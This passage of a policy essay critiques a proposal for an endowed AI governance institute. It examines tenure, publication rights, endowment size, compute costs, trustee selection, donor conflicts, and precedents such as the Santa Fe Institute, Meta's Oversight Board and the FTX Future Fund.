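A senior scholar would cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year including benefits, and would have no teaching or committee work. Visitors would stay for three to six months on stipends of $50,000 to $75,000. As at Princeton, a professor could visit without giving up tenure.

Wallsten wants the founding scholars to commit at least three years to the institute, but he doesn't say how long the institute must commit to them. He calls the senior scholars permanent without saying on what grounds the institute could dismiss them, how much notice they would get, or whether they could leave to work for a developer. Ines would need those answers before she gave up another job. The endowment would secure the institute's income, but a new director could still dismiss her unless her contract prevented it.

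She would also need a written right to publish. Wallsten would bar donors from vetoing research, but he wants editors to work closely with scholars and says the institute can't employ people who refuse to let their work be adapted for policymakers. Good editing would probably make her report more useful, but a director who feared a quarrel with Halden could keep sending it back for revision.

### Whether $250 million is enough

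Wallsten describes a $250 million endowment as enough to fund the institute in perpetuity on an annual budget of $12 million, or 4.8% of the endowment, but this depends on investment returns. If returns beat inflation by 4% a year and the institute kept spending $12 million a year in today's money, the endowment would run out after about 46 years. To last indefinitely at that return, it would need to be $300 million. Even the Institute for Advanced Study needed new gifts to keep up with inflation in its latest financial year.

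Wallsten gives two different accounts of where the money would come from, which is a more serious problem than its running out in 46 years. In the main text, developers pay for the full endowment. In his budget notes, he assumes no endowment income and recommends a mixture of donations, government research grants, membership fees and perhaps a small endowment. A $50 million endowment at 5% would provide $2.5 million a year, so the institute would have to raise another $9.1 million every year. It would then depend on funders much as other nonprofits do.

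Wallsten would start with a small commitment, probably from two or three developers and one or two foundations. Over the next two years, the institute would hire its first scholars and raise the endowment, using the scholars' early research to persuade donors of the institute's value. He wants the institute to prove its intellectual quality before it asks for such a large sum.

But if Ines joined in the first year, her report on Halden could appear while Halden was deciding whether to give $80 million. The director would have a strong reason to publish something else first. The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research was in a similar position for its first nine years, though its scientists weren't studying the donor. Developers could avoid this by giving the full endowment before the first scholar arrived. Or foundations with no stake in AI could pay for the early years. Wallsten estimates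 that the first three would cost between $15 million and $23 million.

### The Santa Fe Institute

Wallsten's closest structural model is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. A group that included the chemist George Cowan and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann founded it in 1984 to study complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems, that don't fit into one academic discipline. It has a small resident faculty and many affiliated researchers with jobs elsewhere. Its scholars choose their own subjects and have no programme directors. Companies can pay to join a network that gives them access to the institute's ideas, but under the institute's rules they can't direct its research.

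The Santa Fe Institute has survived for four decades without belonging to a government or a university, but its finances are less encouraging. Wallsten cites it as an example of an institute that did good work first and raised its endowment afterwards, but he also reports that it never raised the $300 million its founders hoped for and still relies on uncertain yearly income. It spent $11.4 million in 2022 and $9.2 million in 2023, and ran a deficit in both years.

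Its research is also less likely to drive away member companies. According to its operating principles, it has "in general avoided becoming involved in matters of policy", and a company that pays to hear about ant colonies has little reason to leave because of the findings. If Halden joined a similar network at Wallsten's institute, Halden could cancel its membership after Ines's report without breaking any rule against directing research.

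### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a better test of whether people can criticise the company that pays them. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board and added $150 million in 2022.

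The board has used its freedom to criticise Meta publicly. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme. Three months later the board faulted Meta for announcing the changes hastily and not saying whether it had examined their effects on human rights. A company can evidently create a body that embarrasses it, though this criticism came after Meta had made the changes.

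The trust is not a permanent endowment, however. Facebook (now Meta) expected the first $130 million to last about six years. Because the gift is irrevocable, Meta can't take back what it has given, but it can refuse to give more. The board therefore has reason to care what Meta thinks whenever the trust runs low. Wallsten's full endowment would avoid this problem if it were large enough from the beginning.

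Wallsten also writes that trustees, rather than Meta, select the board's members. But Meta, then called Facebook, chose the first co-chairs itself and chose the other early members jointly with them. The trustees formally appointed them.

### What computing would add

Wallsten's $300,000 for computing, data and library access would suit people who read policies and build economic models. Technical researchers now need much more. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at OpenAI's customer prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which took the figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Spending the whole $300,000 on agents would cover one researcher at that rate for 125 days.

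Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher, or $8.4 million for all 14. At a spending rate of 4.8%, that would require another $175 million of capital, for a total endowment of $425 million. The next table shows how the total changes with the spending rate and each researcher's daily use of AI, assuming everything else costs $12 million a year.

| Extra AI use per researcher per day | Yearly budget | Endowment at 3% | Endowment at 4% | Endowment at 4.8% |
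|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.0 million | $400 million | $300 million | $250 million |
| $1,200 | $16.2 million | $540 million | $405 million | $338 million |
| $2,400 | $20.4 million | $680 million | $510 million | $425 million |
| $4,800 | $28.8 million | $960 million | $720 million | $600 million |
| $23,000 | $92.5 million | $3.08 billion | $2.31 billion | $1.93 billion |

The last row uses the highest figure Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported for an AI researcher. Few safety researchers would need that much. But the $2,400 covers only agent use, so a researcher who trained experimental models would need more money for computers.

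These estimates could soon be out of date. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. One more doubling would raise the amount an institute needs to keep up from $425 million to $600 million. Growth that fast can't last long, and cheaper models may reduce the cost of a given task. Nobody yet knows what a technical researcher will need in 2030, which makes a fixed endowment risky for this kind of work.

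OpenAI's spending may also be a poor guide to what safety researchers need. The Rundown AI notes that the figures measure activity rather than quality, and that some OpenAI staff complained about "AI slop". A safety researcher who designs a few careful experiments could spend far less than someone trying to build the next model.

An institute could also hire fewer people. The median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If Wallsten's institute made a similar trade, it would have eight researchers instead of 14. At $2,400 a day for each researcher, its budget would be about $15.5 million and its endowment would be $323 million.

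A donor who wanted technical researchers to be independent should give them enough cash to buy AI from any supplier, rather than credits from one developer. The computing for Ines's comparison of two dates would cost almost nothing, so Wallsten's original budget would be enough for her.

### What happened to the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated FHI's largest grant for Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. By September it had committed about $160 million.

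In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the company could not pay them all. The fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A researcher who had been promised a second year of salary but not yet paid it lost it within days, though nobody had objected to her work.

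An institute with its own diversified endowment could have kept paying the same researcher after the donor went bankrupt, or if he had changed his mind, lost interest in AI or disliked her findings.

An endowment would not have protected her if its capital had come from FTX, which had misused customers' deposits. The people who ran FTX's bankruptcy tried to recover money from charities as well as companies. The Effective Ventures charities, one of which had handled Open Philanthropy's grant for FHI's administration, agreed to return nearly $27 million, everything they had received from FTX in 2022.

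An "irrevocable" gift therefore binds the donor but not necessarily the donor's creditors. American courts can reverse some gifts that an insolvent donor made in the previous few years, even if the charity did nothing wrong. The leading AI developers show no sign of fraud like FTX's, but an institute should still check where its endowment came from and avoid spending most of it in the first few years.

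### Who would choose the trustees

Under Wallsten's proposal, donors would get no seats on the board, no veto and no right to take money back. Trustees' terms would end in different years, so nobody could replace them all at once, and the rules on conflicts of interest would be public. The Rockefeller family had far more power over the trustees of its medical institute.

Wallsten doesn't say who would choose the first trustees. The founding gift from developers and foundations is supposed to pay for setting up the board, so the donors would probably have a large say in who sits on it. Wallsten recognizes this danger and cites research finding that founders have the most influence when an institution is created and can build their preferences into its rules.

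Halden could influence the institute without a seat on the board if it helped pick seven trustees who all admired the company. They could appoint a friendly director, who could hire scholars with no interest in broken promises. Staggered terms might make this worse, because the original trustees would help choose each replacement. To reduce this risk, universities and learned societies that take no money from developers could nominate most of the first board. The institute could also give the first trustees short terms and forbid them to choose their successors.

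### How much of the money comes from AI developers

Most philanthropic money for AI safety has so far come from older fortunes. By one rough estimate, donors will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, about three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion to all causes since it began, mostly with money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose wealth came from Facebook.

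Even this money is not clearly separate from AI development. Facebook's parent company, Meta, trains advanced models. Longterm Wiki, which is not a very reliable source, estimated Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at 0.8% to 2.5%, worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, led Anthropic's first big investment round.

Much more money is coming from AI developers. Anthropic's founders have pledged $112 billion, and Pollard reports that the company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut. According to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), Anthropic matches some employees' donations at up to three to one. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

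Most of this will probably go to other causes, such as health and poverty. But if the founders kept their promise and gave AI safety nonprofits 1% of the $112 billion, that gift would equal about 70% of what those nonprofits will receive from all donors in 2026. Within a few years, developers' shares could easily be the field's main source of money.

Semafor expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to handle much of this new giving. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Anthropic, but the two have close personal ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. If Ines applied to Coefficient Giving to study Anthropic, she might wonder whether these ties would affect the decision, even if the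 staff judged her proposal fairly.

Such fortunes could easily pay for a $250 million endowment, which is about 0.2% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. But the value of their pledge depends on the share price. In January, Fortune (2026) put the wealth of each of the seven founders at around $3.7 billion, so the 80% they pledged would have been worth about $21 billion. By November the pledge was worth more than five times as much, and it could fall just as fast.

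### Shares in the company under study

Suppose Halden's founders gave an institute $425 million in Halden shares and it kept them all. At a spending rate of 4.8%, the endowment would support a budget of $20.4 million. If the shares fell by 60%, the endowment would be worth $170 million and the budget would fall to $8.2 million. The institute would have to dismiss more than half its staff, perhaps just when Halden was in trouble and most needed watching.

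The institute could sell the shares and buy a wide range of investments, but an ordinary index fund would still leave it exposed to AI companies. Around a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, is in a few technology firms that are spending heavily on AI. If those firms' shares also fell by 60% and nothing else changed, the endowment would lose about 20%. If the institute kept AI companies to a tenth of its investments, it would lose only 6%, and its budget would fall from $20.4 million to $19.2 million.

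Diversifying can be expensive if the shares keep rising. FTX had bought about 8% of Anthropic, and the people who ran its bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for around $1.3 billion. It would now be worth tens of billions. An institute that sold early might also miss large gains, but its purpose would be to pay researchers for a long time, and it could do that without maximizing its wealth.

The institute should sell donated shares on a fixed timetable published in advance, such as equal amounts each month for a year. Otherwise, if it sold Halden shares shortly before releasing Ines's report, people could accuse it of profiting from the damage. Donors who can't yet sell or transfer their shares could give cash first or wait until they can. The institute should not count a pledge as part of its endowment until it receives the gift.

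Several donors with different kinds of wealth would help too. If Halden's founders gave a third, a foundation with money from property gave a third, and an insurer gave the rest, Halden would have less influence over the choice of trustees. Wallsten recommends a mixture of sources for this reason, and warns that relying on a single funder, even a well-meaning one, is as dangerous as relying on a government.

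### His objections and his replies

Wallsten gives several reasons why his own proposal might be wrong. One is that AI regulation can protect the largest companies, because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. He replies that the institute would not assume that regulation is good, and that its work would include finding out when regulation does harm. That is a fair answer, but if the largest developers had paid for the institute, they might prefer it to recommend costly rules for everyone rather than report that such rules protected them.

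Another objection is that AI may be impossible to govern separately from computing in general. Wallsten cites American limits on chip exports to China. Smugglers have got around them, and more efficient software reduces the number of chips a developer needs. He thinks the limits are still worth keeping because they gain time, but that governments need research to design something more lasting. He allows that researchers might conclude that some risks can't be governed and that society should prepare for them instead.

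Other experts would rather adapt institutions that already work. For example, AI could have international safety standards like aviation's, and governments could restrict trade with countries that ignore them. Wallsten replies that nobody understands competition in AI well enough to know which institutions to copy, though he admits that people can reasonably dispute this.

His reply is less convincing about existing research groups. He praises several of them but complains that they depend on short grants and do only part of the work. Donors could solve the first problem by endowing one of them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, already has staff who know the field. A new institute would have more freedom to choose its people and rules, but it would need several years to become fully staffed.

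Wallsten proposes one large institute rather than the many smaller bodies some people would prefer. He argues that smaller bodies would need a common vocabulary and that the field has too few good people to divide among several new institutes, but he wants others to follow his. Two institutes with $125 million endowments could each spend about $6 million a year, roughly what he expects his own to spend in its second year. Each would have fewer scholars, but they could correct the other institute's mistakes, a check that the Eugenics Record Office needed and did not get for many years.

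The most basic objection is that AI is not a single problem that an institute can solve. Nuclear weapons belonged to a few governments and posed an obvious danger, whereas millions of people use AI for many purposes. Perhaps its rules will develop piecemeal, as the internet's did. Wallsten replies that the internet's rules also failed in ways that democracies are still trying to fix. He calls the institute "a bet worth considering seriously" and argues that an unnecessary one would waste about $12 million a year, while the lack of a necessary one could cost far more.

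This argument could justify almost any cheap institute with an important subject. To judge whether this one is worth funding, a donor would also need to estimate the chance that 14 scholars would change what governments or companies do. Wallsten gives no estimate and concedes that we can't know whether RAND's ideas would have appeared without RAND. The $12 million also doesn't include the value of the work those scholars would have done elsewhere, which matters in such a small field.

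### A permanent institute in a field that changes every month

AI is changing much faster than Wallsten's institute would grow. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could finish without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, though a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the rise. Wallsten expects to have a full staff only in the fourth or fifth year, which would be 2030 or 2031 if the institute opened in early 2027. By then AI agents might do much of the analysis he wants to hire people for.

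Wallsten thinks the speed makes his case stronger. He argues that specific rules soon go out of date, so it is better to invest in people who can keep judging new ones. This is a good reason to let researchers change subjects, but it doesn't follow that the funding must be permanent.

How long funding should last depends partly on the subject. A study of how to trick Halden's current model may be useless in a year. Whether companies keep their safety promises will probably still matter in 2040, even if Halden no longer exists, and a record going back to 2027 would be more valuable then than one only a month old. Permanent funding is much better suited to long-term work of this kind.

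A donor who thinks the next decade is the most important could let the institute spend its capital. If investments earn 4% a year above inflation, $250 million could pay for:

- $30.8 million a year for 10 years
- $22.5 million a year for 15 years
- $18.4 million a year for 20 years.

The gift that supports Wallsten's 14 scholars at $12 million a year could instead pay for the technical institute for about 17 years, including $2,400 of AI per researcher per day. That is slightly longer than Janelia plans to work on one research area.

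The disadvantage is that everyone would need another job at about the same time. In the last few years Ines and her colleagues might all be thinking about Halden's salaries, and Halden could wait for its critics to be gone. The institute could reduce the pressure by setting aside two years of salary for each researcher and by telling new recruits exactly when the money would end. It would also have to stop offering seven-year posts at least seven years before it closed.

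Wallsten says the institute's founders should revise or abandon it if, after five years, its research has not demonstrably informed a single policy decision, regulation or company's choice. He wants people with no stake in its survival to judge. One decision is a low bar, and an institute could probably find an official willing to say that its work had helped. But the test could be unfair to a critic. If Ines proved that Halden had broken its promise and both Halden and the government ignored her, her report would not count toward the test, even though the public would have learned something important.

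Trustees friendly to Halden could also silence the institute without vetoing a report, by declaring after five years that its work had made no difference and closing it. The founding documents should therefore require the outside reviewers to agree to any closure and oblige the institute to honour every researcher's contract. Any money left over should go to another organisation that studies developers and takes no money from them.
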